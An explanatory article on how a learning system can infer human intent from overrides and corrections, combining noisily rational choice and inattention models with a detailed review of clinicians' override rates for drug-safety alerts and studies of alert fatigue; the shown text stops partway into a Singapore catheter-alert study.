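# What human overrides and corrections tell a learning system about intent

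## Overrides as evidence: the basic model

People who work with automated systems can usually overrule them, and often do. Doctors dismiss drug warnings, bystanders push a robot arm off its path, and programmers reject plans from a coding agent (a language model that writes and runs software with some independence). Logs record most of these overrides, and builders would like to use them to make systems behave more as people want. But people overrule a machine because of their own habits, skill or hurry, or the layout of the screen, as well as because of what the machine did. Learning from an override therefore means inferring how much more likely it makes it that the system was wrong.

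An *override* is a person's decision to act against a system's warning, advice or chosen action. A *correction* is an override that also supplies a replacement, such as a new path for a robot arm or new wording for a sentence. An *intervention*, or takeover, is the moment a supervisor takes control from a running system, together with what the supervisor does next.

### One dismissed warning

A doctor orders a drug for a patient who already takes another one. The hospital's clinical decision support (software that shows clinicians warnings or reminders while they order drugs or open a patient's record) displays a message that the two drugs interact. The doctor clicks the message away and signs the order. At least five things could lie behind that click:

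- The warning was wrong: the interaction is not real, or is too slight to matter.
- The warning was right in general but not for this patient, who has taken both drugs for years without harm.
- The warning was right, and the doctor will deal with the danger another way, for instance by ordering blood tests.
- The doctor did not read it.
- The doctor read it and misjudged.

Each of these is plausible. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review of 23 studies, lists "clinically irrelevant", "patients have already tolerated this combination" and "will monitor as recommended" among the most common reasons clinicians gave for overriding interaction warnings. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of primary care, the plan to monitor accounted for 218 of the 496 overrides, and reviewers judged 158 of the 496 inappropriate. Some warnings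 may also go unread. In *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, which covers two Saudi hospitals, roughly two thirds of the reasons that staff typed in were strings like "CCCC" or "Gjgfh". Staff may still have read those warnings, but such entries hardly suggest close attention.

Each cause of an override calls for a different response from the learner. Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026) describe these responses for clinical AI in *Learning from Disagreement*. If the doctor knew something that was missing from the chart, the system needs better data about patients. If doctor and system had the same facts and still disagreed, the system should revise its view of what is good for the patient. An override for lack of time teaches nothing about the advice, and the learner should discard it. If a clinic's protocol forced the override, the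 system should learn the protocol. If the clinician lacked the skill to carry out the advice, the clinician needs help and the advice should stay as it is. They acknowledge that the log does not label overrides by cause, so the learner has to infer the cause from patterns. Their list also leaves out an important case, the doctor who never read the advice.

### Noisily rational choice

A learner needs a rule that links what people do to what they want. Designers usually start by representing what a person wants as a *reward function*, which gives a behaviour a numerical score for how good it is. They often build the score from *features*, which are measurable aspects of behaviour such as the height at which a robot carries a cup or the length of an email, and the reward function gives each feature a weight. *Reward inference* means estimating a person's reward function from what the person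 does.

Nobody chooses perfectly, so the rule has to allow for mistakes. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, adopt a formula that psychologists and economists had long used:

P(choice) ∝ exp(β × reward of that choice)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing the expression by its sum over all the options the person had gives the probability of each choice. This is the *noisily rational* or *Boltzmann* model, under which people choose better options exponentially more often than worse ones. The parameter β (beta) sets how reliably they do so. If one of two options is better by one unit of reward, the person picks it 50% of the time when β = 0, 73% when β = 1, and 95% when β = 3. As β grows, this approaches 100%.

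Reward inference uses Bayes' rule to invert the formula. The learner starts with a degree of belief in each candidate reward function, multiplies it by the probability of the observed choice under that candidate, and rescales so that the beliefs add up to one. Jeon and colleagues show that the same method applies to comparisons, demonstrations, shoves and switching a robot off, provided that someone can specify the person's options and the robot behaviour each one corresponds to. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) still uses the formula, applying it to demonstrations, corrections and presses of an off switch.

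Choices alone do not reveal β. Only the product of β and reward enters the formula, so choices cannot distinguish a careful person with mild preferences from a careless person with strong ones. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that estimating β therefore requires a calibration task with a known reward. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) ran such a calibration in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. They gave simulated and real people a known reward function to pursue, fitted β to the results, and used the fitted value to infer unknown rewards. In their simulations, overestimating β did much more harm than underestimating it. When a person picks a worse option by mistake, the probability of that pick under the true reward function shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises, so a learner that overestimates β confidently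 rejects the true reward function. A learner that underestimates β just stays unsure for longer.

### Adding inattention

Under the noisily rational model, mistakes become vanishingly rare as the stakes rise. But a doctor who clicks without reading will miss a lethal drug combination as readily as a trivial one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on people's choices between short video clips. To handle the same problem, they assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people still make some errors even when one clip is far better.

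A hurried doctor, though, dismisses the advice rather than answering at random. This is a *habitual response*, a dismissal or approval that a person gives without reading what is on the screen, and it needs its own term in the model. Let h be the probability that the person dismisses the advice without reading it. Otherwise, with probability 1 − h, the person reads the advice and dismisses it with probability a if it is wrong and b if it is right. "Wrong" here means wrong for this patient, so a warning that holds only in general counts as wrong. A doctor may dismiss right advice after misjudging it or because they are handling the danger some other way, and both cases add to b. The noisily rational model can supply both a and b, since they are the probabilities that an attentive person picks "dismiss" over "accept" in the two situations.

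Psychologists who measure perception use a very similar model. *Adaptive stimulus selection for multi-alternative psychometric functions with lapses* (Bak and Pillow, 2018) describes an observer who sometimes lapses and otherwise makes a noisily rational choice. During a lapse, the observer answers from a fixed distribution that ignores the stimulus, such as one that always dismisses.

The strength of a piece of evidence is its *likelihood ratio*: how many times more probable an observation is under one explanation than under another. If the advice was wrong, the probability of a dismissal is h + (1 − h)a. If the advice was right, it is h + (1 − h)b. So the likelihood ratio of a dismissal, in favour of "the advice was wrong", is

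[h + (1 − h)a] / [h + (1 − h)b]

A fairly competent reader might have a = 0.95 and b = 0.10. If everyone reads the warning (h = 0), the ratio is 0.95/0.10 = 9.5, and a learner that began at even odds ends up about 90% sure that the warning was wrong. If people click through without reading four times in five (h = 0.8), the ratio is (0.80 + 0.19)/(0.80 + 0.02) = 0.99/0.82, or about 1.2, and the same learner ends up only 55% sure. About twelve doctors would then have to dismiss the same warning independently to provide as much evidence as one dismissal by a doctor who certainly read it.

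Unlike the evidence from an override, the evidence from an acceptance does not depend on h. A person can accept only after reading, so the probability of an acceptance is (1 − h)(1 − b) if the advice was right and (1 − h)(1 − a) if it was wrong. The factor (1 − h) cancels, leaving a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.05 = 18 in favour of right advice.

| h | Dismissal: ratio for "wrong" | Acceptance: ratio for "right" | Right warnings that people accept |
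| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 9.5 | 18 | 90% |
| 0.2 | 3.4 | 18 | 72% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 18 | 45% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 18 | 18% |
| 0.95 | 1.04 | 18 | 4.5% |

The response that goes against the habit keeps its full evidential weight but becomes rare, as the last column shows. A learner in a click-through environment therefore gets many nearly uninformative dismissals and a few informative acceptances. Singh and colleagues' claim that an override is a signal and not noise is true for an attentive doctor but mostly false at h = 0.8, where the information comes from the cases in which the doctor followed the system's advice.

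People can also approve by default. Someone who must confirm every step of a process may start pressing "yes" without looking. The algebra is the same with approvals and rejections swapped. At h = 0.8, an approval favours "right" by a factor of only 0.98/0.81, again about 1.2, while a rejection favours "wrong" by a factor of 9.5 at any h. Singh and colleagues describe a clinician like this, early in her career, who accepts 95% of all recommendations. They call her acceptance "nearly uninformative", but a naive learner would count it as agreement.

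In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) reviewed the charts behind 382 drug alerts from an emergency department in Seoul. Of the 28 alerts that the reviewers judged right, doctors followed 13 and overrode 15. Of the 354 that they judged wrong, doctors overrode 340 and followed 8, with 6 undecidable. Doctors were therefore only about 1.8 times as likely to override a wrong alert as a right one, but about 20 times as likely to follow a right alert as a wrong one. The model predicts this imbalance, though the figures are rough because few alerts were followed, the sample came only from frequently overridden alert types, and agreement between reviewers was moderate at best.

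### Where the cancellation fails

In the Seoul study, many doctors who had apparently accepted an alert ordered the same drug again within 48 hours. In the raw log, correct alerts were about as common among the overridden cases (14 of 200) as among the accepted ones (14 of 182), so a logged acceptance gave almost no information about whether the alert was correct. Finding the genuine acceptances required a chart review.

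The figure of 18 for an acceptance assumes that habitual clicks always land on the other response. At h = 0.8, if one habitual click in a hundred lands on "accept" by accident, the ratio drops to about 10, and if one in twenty does, it drops to 4.4. In the extreme case, an inattentive person is equally likely to give either response. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models paid annotators of language-model answers this way. A hidden variable records whether the annotator took care over an item, and if not, the label is a fair coin flip. With that kind of inattention in the worked example at h = 0.8, both ratios fall to about 1.4, because neither response goes against the habit. A designer therefore has to know what people do when they are not paying attention before trusting the rarer response.

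The cancellation also assumes that h is the same for right and wrong advice, which it may not be. Doctors may learn to recognise useless warnings by their colour or first word and skip only those. If they skip 90% of wrong warnings and 60% of right ones, an acceptance favours the advice being right by 72 to 1. If the two figures are swapped, the ratio is 4.5 to 1. The idea that lapses are simple inattention is also open to dispute. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* attributes them to exploration and fits a separate lapse rate for each side of the choice.

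The value of b can also vary. Singh and colleagues imagine 50 primary-care doctors who receive sound advice to start a heart-failure drug, of whom 35 override it because they have never managed the drug themselves. Here b is 0.70, so a dismissal favours "wrong" by less than 1.4 to 1, even though every doctor read the advice. A learner still using b = 0.10 would conclude from the 35 overrides that the advice was bad and would stop giving it.

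### Finding out h

The *override rate*, the share of alerts that people dismiss or act against, is not enough to determine h. In a hospital with inattentive doctors (h = 0.8) where half of all alerts are wrong, doctors dismiss about 90% of them. Doctors also dismiss about 90% in a hospital where h = 0 and about 95% of alerts are wrong.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, face the same ambiguity with chatbot users who choose between two answers, one from each of two models. A user who picks the first model's answer 60% of the time might be fully attentive and find it better in 60% of cases. Or the user might find it better every time and be only one-fifth attentive, on a scale where zero is a coin toss. The clicks cannot separate the two. Cai and Li get out of the difficulty with outside knowledge: experts label a few dozen comparisons, which fixes how often the first model really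 does better, and each user's attentiveness then follows from the click record. Another way is to plant questions with an obvious answer. *Psychophysical measurements in children* describes such "catch trials" as a means of estimating how often a participant lapses, since no single response can reveal a lapse. In a hospital the equivalent would be a warning that no doctor who read it could dismiss, and the share of doctors who dismissed it would be a direct estimate of h. (Whether a hospital should plant fake warnings in a system that already shows too many is another matter.)

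Any such estimate is an average, and h varies from person to person and from hour to hour. It tends to rise under *alert fatigue*, a decline in the quality of people's responses caused by the number, repetition or irrelevance of alerts. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets β change with every judgement instead of keeping it constant. A language model estimates how likely a given preference is to reflect a known cognitive bias, and the learner lowers β as that likelihood rises. Models trained this way chose the biased answer less often, even when biased labels outnumbered sound ones three to one. However, the labels were synthetic, built from test questions about known biases, so how well the method detects fatigue in real use is not yet known.

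### What a correction adds

A learning system gets more information from a correction than from a dismissal, which is a single bit. A correction shows that someone acted, when they acted, and what they replaced the original with.

A person who intervenes has chosen to act rather than do nothing. Jeon and colleagues treat pressing an off switch as a choice between two paths, the one where the robot halts and the one it was about to follow, and the press counts as evidence that the first is better. Doing nothing is also the default for a person standing beside a robot, so the mixture model applies here too. Letting the robot carry on may mean that the person approves or that they were looking elsewhere, whereas a deliberate push goes against the default and so keeps its weight as evidence. The kind of intervention is also informative, because someone who switches the robot off could have nudged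 it instead.

A person who makes an emergency stop also chooses when to make it. Ghosal and colleagues model the probability of stopping at a given time as rising exponentially with the reward of the path up to that time. A stop after four seconds is therefore evidence that things were going well enough until then and were about to get worse. The model assumes that the person can see the whole planned path beforehand, which a startled bystander cannot do.

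The replacement is the most informative part of an override and the easiest to over-interpret. A cautious learner concludes only that the new path is better than the old one. A bolder learner concludes that this push was better than every other push the person could have given, and adjusts the weight of every feature that changed. The bolder learner learns more from each correction, but it assumes that people correct precisely. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) point out in *Physical Interaction as Communication* that someone who pushes a robot's coffee cup closer to the table may tilt the cup without meaning to.

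## Drug-safety alerts: how often doctors override them and how often they are right

Researchers have counted dismissed drug warnings for more than twenty years. In many of the studies, clinicians later reviewed the patients' charts and judged whether each dismissal was right. These judgements, which click logs lack, make it possible to check how reliably an override indicates bad advice.

### How an alert works

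*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covered 36 primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. When a clinician ordered a drug, the software checked it against the patient's active medications, using about 5,000 rules about pairs of drugs. A match produced an alert at one of three levels. Level 1 alerts were for life-threatening interactions, and the clinician had to stop the interacting drug before going on. Level 2 alerts were for interactions likely to cause serious injury, and the clinician could cancel the order or override the alert by picking a reason from a short menu, such as "Will monitor as recommended". Level 3 alerts were for milder interactions and appeared without interrupting the clinician.

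Only level 2 alerts could produce an override, since clinicians could not refuse a level 1 alert and did not have to answer a level 3 alert. The override rate of such a system therefore depends partly on how a committee assigns alerts to levels. If a hospital moves its most trivial alerts from level 2 to level 3, its override rate will probably fall even though doctors behave as before.

Other alerts use laboratory results. Cho, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, studied one such alert in the same practices. The software used a patient's age, weight and a blood test to estimate how well the kidneys were clearing drugs from the blood. If clearance was poor, it changed the suggested dose or frequency and linked to alternative drugs.

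### Rates across hospitals

The 23 studies in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* report average override rates between 46.2% and 96.2%. For drug interaction alerts alone, the preprint *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reports a pooled override rate of 79.8% (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%). Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%.

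An override is *appropriate*, or justified, if reviewers judge it clinically right using the patient's chart and written criteria. In the review, 29.4% to 100% of overrides met this standard, depending on the study. Both extremes come from narrow studies. Cho and colleagues found 29.4% for kidney alerts, and the 100% comes from outpatients whose records listed a definite anaphylactic reaction to the drug.

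The type of alert matters a great deal. Taken study by study, the figures in the review give these ranges:

| Subject of the alert | Alerts that clinicians override | Overrides that reviewers judge appropriate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Allergies | 46–91% | 83–100% |
| Duplicate drugs | 29–96% | 82–98% |
| Doses | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Drug interactions | 56–96% | 0–84% |
| Older patients | 2–87% | 14–57% |
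| Kidney function | 74–97% | 12–88% |

Reviewers usually agree with doctors' decisions to override allergy alerts. Slight, Beeler and Seger (2016) examined more than 150,000 of these alerts in one health system, where clinicians overrode 81% of those for hospital patients and 77% of those for outpatients. Independent reviewers approved more than 96% of the overrides they examined. Allergy records are often out of date or too broad, and many patients have already taken the drug without a reaction. For kidney alerts, however, most of the studies found that only a minority of overrides were justified.

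Some of the review's numbers are not supported when checked. Its summary gives 63.4% as the lowest appropriateness rate for allergy alerts and 95% as the highest for interactions, but its study-by-study table lists those figures only as override rates. The review attributes the 46.2% at the bottom of its headline range to a 2018 study of inpatients by Nanji and colleagues, but that study's own figure for allergy, interaction and duplicate alerts combined is 73.3%. Another study in the table has a rate of 46%, so the range barely changes. The 0% for interactions is correct but is based on only 15 overrides, and the doctor had selected "inaccurate warning" as the reason for all of them.

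### One study in full: 496 overrides

Between 2009 and 2011, the Harvard-affiliated practices generated 24,849 drug-interaction alerts. Clinicians accepted about 40% and overrode the other 14,966. The hospitals had already cut back their alert rules to reduce false alarms, so *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* studied a fairly well-tuned system.

The researchers kept only clinicians who had received at least 20 alerts, ranked them by override rate, and took the top 62. They drew eight overrides at random from each, for a sample of 496, or 3.3% of the total. The main result, that 68.2% of the sampled overrides were appropriate, therefore describes the clinicians with the highest override rates and is not an estimate for the clinics as a whole.

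The review had two stages. First, a panel of physicians and pharmacists looked at the pair of drugs. If the combination was dangerous enough, the override counted as inappropriate, whatever the clinician had promised to monitor. One such pair is sildenafil, a drug for erectile dysfunction, and nitroglycerin, a heart drug, which together can make blood pressure drop sharply. But if the clinician had said that the patient already tolerated the combination, that there was no reasonable alternative, or that there was some "other" reason, the case went to the second stage, a chart review.

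This rule affected the result more than is apparent from the headline figure of 68.2%, which combines a group of overrides that passed automatically with a group in which about half failed. The published counts imply that the 338 appropriate overrides included all 78 marked "already tolerated" and all 80 where the clinician picked "other" and typed nothing. In another 302 cases, the clinician promised to monitor the patient or adjust the dose, and only 156 of these (52%) passed the first stage.

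In the second stage, a pharmacist checked the charts of the 338 appropriate overrides to see whether the clinicians had done what they said. If a clinician had promised to monitor the patient, the pharmacist looked for a test within a set time, such as two weeks for the heart drug digoxin. If a clinician had said the patient tolerated the combination, the pharmacist checked that the newer drug had been started long enough ago for its level in the body to settle. Clinicians had carried out the intended action in 214 cases (63.3%), but had completed the monitoring in only 43 of the 121 cases where they had promised it. Staff physicians carried out the intended action in 67 of 143 cases and medical assistants in 33 of 34, though the sample included only five assistants.

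Of the 158 inappropriate overrides, 45 risked a severe fall in blood pressure, 34 risked serotonin syndrome (a dangerous excess of the chemical messenger serotonin), and 26 risked damage to the heart or its rhythm. Smaller groups risked seizures, infection or priapism (a prolonged and painful erection). These were risks of the drug pairs, and the study did not count how many patients came to harm.

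### The same alerts at 68% and at 12%

The review's table gives a puzzling appropriateness rate of 12% for drug-interaction overrides in a 2014 study by Nanji and colleagues. That study covered outpatient alerts of all kinds from the same three years as the study of 496 overrides, and the two research teams overlap heavily.

The two teams almost certainly worked from the same log, so different alerts cannot explain the gap. Both studies have an override rate of 60.2% for interaction alerts. The number of these alerts also nearly matches, at about 24,900 in the 2014 study (15.8% of 157,483) and 24,849 in the other.

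Sampling is not a promising explanation either. The 68.2% comes from the heaviest overriders. Someone who overrides nearly everything is not being selective, so if anything their overrides should be justified less often than other people's, and a broader sample should give a higher figure. The effect may also be small. Cho and colleagues sampled frequent and less frequent overriders of kidney alerts separately and found that 28.4% and 31.6% of their overrides, respectively, were appropriate.

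The remaining possible explanation is the criteria. The 2014 team developed its own for each alert type, from chart reviews and the literature. Among the 496 overrides, the appropriate share falls from 68% to 43% (214) if the clinician must also have carried out the intended action. It falls to 13% (64) if reviewers also reject "already tolerated" and "other", and count only cases where the promised monitoring or dose change took place. Nothing indicates that the 2014 reviewers used this exact rule, but differences in criteria alone could produce a gap of this size.

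The other possibility is a copying error. In the 2014 study's summary, kidney alerts have the lowest appropriateness, at 12%, but the review's table lists 12% for both kidney and interaction alerts. Cho and colleagues, from the same research group, cite 63% as the interaction figure from their earlier work. The review also gives 53.4% in one place as the override rate in the 496-override study, but that figure is the share of the sampled overrides that came from the ten most common pairs of drug classes.

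Some evidence supports the 12% figure. The 2014 study reports that 53% of overrides were appropriate on average. A simple average of the eight alert types in the review's table is 56% if 12% of drug-interaction overrides were appropriate, and 63% if 68% were, so the lower figure fits slightly better. But the study's average depends on how many overrides of each type the team reviewed. Stricter criteria seem slightly more likely than an error to explain the 12%, but that figure is too uncertain to rely on heavily.

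Criteria differ even more between hospitals. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the share of *inappropriate* interaction overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. The low end matches the figure from a hospital in *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, where prescribers overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions. Pharmacists reviewed some of those overrides and made a recommendation in 3.2% of cases. This is a lenient test, because a pharmacist may not comment on a choice that a strict reviewer would mark as wrong.

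At the opposite extreme, Edrees, Amato and Wong (2020), in *High-priority drug-drug interaction clinical decision support overrides*, examined more than 16,000 interaction alerts. Clinicians overrode nearly 96% of them, and reviewers judged 45.4% of the overrides appropriate. Clinicians overrode 87% of the high-priority alerts, and reviewers judged only 0.5% of those overrides appropriate. Reviewers can approve almost no overrides if their criteria essentially never allow the two drugs to be combined.

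### What agreement between reviewers measures

The review describes agreement between reviewers as excellent, with kappa values of 0.79 to 0.97. *Kappa* measures how far two people agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two reviewers each judge 70 of 100 overrides appropriate. If they were guessing at those rates, they would agree on about 58 (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58). If they agree on 94, kappa is (0.94 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.86.

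A high kappa means that another reviewer with the same criteria and the same chart would probably reach the same verdict. It does not show that the criteria are right or that the chart is complete. If both reviewers follow a mistaken rule that a certain drug pair is always inappropriate, they will agree on every case involving that pair, including those where the pair was appropriate. If a doctor warned the patient by phone and did not write it down, both reviewers will miss it.

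Reviewers within a study can agree closely on which overrides of kidney alerts were appropriate, yet the rates differ widely between studies. In Cho and colleagues' study, reviewers had a kappa of 0.93 and judged 29.4% of overrides appropriate. In Nanji and colleagues' 2014 study of outpatients in the same health system over the same years, the kappa was 0.89 and the rate was 12%. A later study of inpatients by Nanji and colleagues found a rate of 2.2%.

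In the study of 496 overrides, a second reviewer read 80 charts from the second stage, and the kappa of 0.84 measures agreement on whether the clinician had carried out the intended action. The review lists this kappa as if it concerned the appropriateness of the overrides. The study reports no kappa for the first stage, where the panel sorted appropriate overrides from inappropriate ones.

Reviewers' verdicts are still far better labels than raw clicks. But a system trained on them would learn the reviewers' criteria, so its designers first need to decide whether they agree with those criteria.

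### Harm after overrides

Patient injuries provide a check that depends less on the criteria. The most detailed comparison comes from six intensive care units, where Wong and colleagues followed adult patients from July 2016 to April 2017. According to *Inappropriate overriding of EHR alerts linked to 6-fold increase in adverse events* in Becker's Hospital Review, they studied 2,448 overrides from 712 patient encounters, and reviewers judged 81.6% of the overrides appropriate.

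The team then counted adverse drug events, which are injuries from a medication, both potential and definite. According to the review, there were 16.5 events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. Inappropriate overrides were also associated with intensive care stays that were 2.25 days longer. So the reviewers' judgments of which overrides were appropriate did correspond to differences in patient safety.

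The gap between inappropriate and appropriate overrides differed by alert type. For kidney alerts, there were 30.8 events per 100 inappropriate overrides and none after appropriate ones. For dose alerts, the rates were much closer, at 17.6 and 11.1 per 100. *Evaluation of Harm Associated with High Dose‑Range Clinical Decision Support Overrides* (Wong, Rehr and colleagues, 2018) looked at dose alerts separately and found a wider relative gap, with 5.0 events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 1.3 per 100 appropriate ones.

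These are associations. The sickest patients may need riskier drugs, leave doctors less time to read alerts, and suffer more injuries whether or not doctors override the alerts. Reviewers may also be quicker to call an override a mistake when the chart shows that the patient was hurt.

The intensive care figures show why a system would learn badly from injuries alone, without reviewers' judgments. Even counting potential events, about five in six inappropriate overrides had no recorded event, so the system would count most mistakes as good decisions. It would also count some sound decisions as mistakes. Appropriate overrides were much more common, so the rates imply that they preceded about 55 events, compared with about 74 for inappropriate overrides. Definite injuries can be even rarer. Wong, Amato and Seger (2017), in *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides*,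 started from more than 47,000 overrides in intensive care and identified seven adverse drug events in the sample they reviewed.

Slight, Seger and colleagues (2018), in *The national cost of adverse drug events*, estimated what inappropriate overrides cost across all US hospitals, using rates from the medical literature and a sample of 40,990 inpatients at one Boston hospital. The estimate depends on uncertain judgments about which overrides are inappropriate, and it assumes that other hospitals resemble the ones researchers have studied.

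It is also unclear how much harm doctors would prevent by obeying the alerts. O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed 44 studies, only five of which looked at clinical outcomes. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, based on a search for controlled studies up to the end of 2024, describes the effect of interaction-checking software on patients as unproven. Melissa Baysari, a human factors researcher at the University of Sydney who has led a five-hospital study of the question, takes a similar view in Australian Pharmacist's *Are pop-ups doing more harm than good?*. An alert can be correct by every written criterion and still make no difference to the patient, for instance because the doctor already knew about the danger and was watching for it.

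### What a learner gets wrong by trusting the clicks

Suppose a hospital's software issues 1,000 alerts. Doctors override 900 of them (90%), and 540 of those overrides (60%) are justified. A learner that labels every overridden alert as bad advice will mislabel at least the other 360 (40%).

The damage to the useful alerts is worse than that figure suggests. Assume for now that a justified override means the alert was wrong, and that all 100 accepted alerts were right. Then 460 alerts were right, and the learner has marked 360 of them, or 78%, as bad. If it suppresses the alerts it has marked, it removes that share of the useful warnings. The share is higher still if some of the accepted alerts were wrong.

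Under these assumptions, doctors override every wrong alert and 78% of the right ones. The likelihood ratio from the previous section is therefore 1/0.78, or about 1.3 to 1, so an override is only weak evidence that the alert was wrong. If accepted and overridden alerts were right equally often, the ratio would be 1 and an override would be no evidence either way.

Even 1.3 is probably too generous, because some justified overrides come from doctors who accept the warning and manage the danger another way. In 156 of the 338 appropriate overrides in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, doctors promised to monitor or adjust the dose as recommended. If the same share held here, about 250 of the 540 justified overrides would be responses to correct warnings, and the learner would have mislabelled about 610 of its 900 cases. This estimate is rough because clinicians may pick a menu item just to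 get past the screen, but it suggests that most of the labels could be wrong.

The naive rule, which counts every override as a vote against the alert, does better when nearly all alerts are bad. In the Seoul emergency department that Park and colleagues studied, reviewers judged 14 of 200 overridden alerts to be correct, so the rule would have mislabelled 7%. But a designer cannot tell from the override rate how many of the overridden alerts were bad. In the 2014 outpatient study, clinicians overrode 77.4% of allergy alerts and 78.0% of kidney alerts, and reviewers approved 92% of the allergy overrides and 12% of the kidney overrides. The rule would treat the two types almost identically, and would mislabel 8% of the overridden allergy alerts and 88% of the overridden kidney alerts (71% by Cho and colleagues' more lenient criteria).

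## Alert fatigue and habit: two studies of computer logs

Clinicians may override useful and useless alerts at similar rates because many clinicians have stopped reading them. The usual explanation is alert fatigue, a term that covers several mechanisms with different consequences for a system that learns from clicks.

### Three explanations for mass dismissal

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) separates two of these mechanisms. In *cognitive overload*, clinicians have more information than they have time or attention to sort, and useless alerts make the sorting harder. If overload is the cause, clinicians should respond better as soon as fewer alerts arrive at once. In *desensitisation*, clinicians respond to an alert most when it is new and less with each month of exposure, so a hospital would need to retire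 the alert or change how it looks.

*Alert override as a habitual behavior* (2017) proposes habit as another mechanism. A cue, such as a window popping up, triggers the dismissal, and the clinician repeats it with little conscious intention. A habit should persist even when the clinician isn't overloaded. It should also depend on both how many earlier alerts the clinician saw and how they responded. Someone who has answered every alert for a year has seen many alerts but has not practised dismissing them.

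If overload is the cause, the probability that a clinician dismisses an alert unread (h in the first section) would rise and fall with the current load. If desensitisation is the cause, h would rise with the age of the alert, and if habit is the cause, it would follow the clinician's own record of dismissals.

### Reminders and drug alerts in New York

Ancker and colleagues tested overload and desensitisation using logs from a network of community health centres in and around New York City. The logs covered 112 primary care clinicians (93 physicians and 19 nurse practitioners) from January 2010 to June 2013, and contained 1,266,325 reminders and 326,203 drug alerts. The reminders usually appeared when a clinician opened a patient's record and were about things like vaccines, cancer screening and diabetes tests. The drug alerts appeared during prescribing and warned of interactions and allergies.

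The median clinician received about 4,200 reminders a year and accepted 19% of them. The researchers calculated each clinician's acceptance rate and compared clinicians in different circumstances. The table gives the results for reminders, and its last column shows the factor by which acceptance changed after adjustment for the other measures.

| Measure (median) | Acceptance, clinicians below median | Acceptance, clinicians above median | Adjusted factor |
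| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reminders per visit (3.2) | 26.7% | 15.8% | 0.70 per extra reminder |
| Share of reminders that are repeats (26.2%) | 25.4% | 17.0% | 0.90 per 5 percentage points |
| Visits per year (1,357) | 20.6% | 21.8% | 1.01 per 100 visits |
| Drug alerts per visit (0.7) | 19.8% | 22.7% | 1.91 per extra alert |

A repeat here is an alert the same clinician has already seen for the same patient in the same year. The factors multiply, so a clinician who gets two more reminders per visit than a colleague would accept about half as large a share of them (0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49).

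Ancker and colleagues conclude that the complexity of the work and the repetition of alerts matter, but the amount of work does not. The evidence about the amount of work is weak because it was measured in visits per year, which depend heavily on how many hours someone works. A part-time clinician can have few visits and still rush through each one. Overload also doesn't easily explain why clinicians who saw more drug alerts per visit accepted *more* reminders, since extra interruptions should have left them with less attention. The researchers suspect a hidden difference between patients, such as how many drugs they take.

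A larger problem is that dismissals can cause repeats. Suppose a vaccine reminder reappears at every visit until the clinician accepts it, and each patient visits four times a year. Repeats will make up 47% of the reminders for a clinician who accepts half the time, and 63% for one who accepts a quarter of the time. The clinician who sees more repeats accepts a smaller share of reminders, even though repetition affects neither clinician. Unanswered reminders would also accumulate, raising the number per visit. In the real system, some reminders came back even after an acceptance, but part of the 30% and 10% declines could arise this way.

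Drug alerts showed a similar pattern, but the evidence was weaker. Physicians accepted about 0.2% of them and nurse practitioners 0.9%, rates so low that they had almost no room to fall, which statisticians call a *floor effect*. A clinician who gets 1,000 drug alerts a year and accepts 0.3% of them accepts three. If fatigue halved that rate, the difference would be one or two alerts, which chance could easily hide. Each five-percentage-point rise in the share of repeats multiplied acceptance of drug alerts by 0.84, a steeper drop than for reminders, but the 95% confidence interval (0.68 to 1.03) includes 1, which would mean no effect.

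Such a low acceptance rate is also a problem for a learning system. At 0.3%, the whole log would contain only about a thousand accepted drug alerts, and the system had more than 3,000 distinct alerts in use. That is about one acceptance for every three distinct alerts, far too few to learn which ones clinicians find useful.

To test desensitisation, the researchers studied six reminders that the clinics had launched during the study and kept running for at least six months. They tracked how often 46 clinicians accepted each reminder from month to month. Only one, a flu vaccine reminder, showed an early peak in acceptance followed by a drop. Patients who come in late in the flu season have often had the vaccine elsewhere, so that drop probably had nothing to do with fatigue. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for about six months and then declined, and the remaining three showed no clear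 pattern.

The test involved only six reminders, and the clinicians had seen others before, because the network had used the same record system since 2003. If clinicians had already grown used to pop-up reminders in general, a new one that looked like the rest would be less effective from the start, and its acceptance rate would stay flat. The test is therefore evidence against the idea that people tire of each message separately, but it provides little evidence about whether they grow numb to alerts in general.

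### The catheter alert in Singapore

Wang, Goh and colleagues (2022), in *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override*, studied a single alert from its first day. A hospital campus in Singapore introduced it in March 2017 for patients whose urinary catheter had been in place for a long time, because these catheters often cause infections. The alert asked the doctor to order the catheter's removal or give a reason for keeping it. The doctor could also click "dismiss", but the alert then came back the next time the doctor opened the patient's record.

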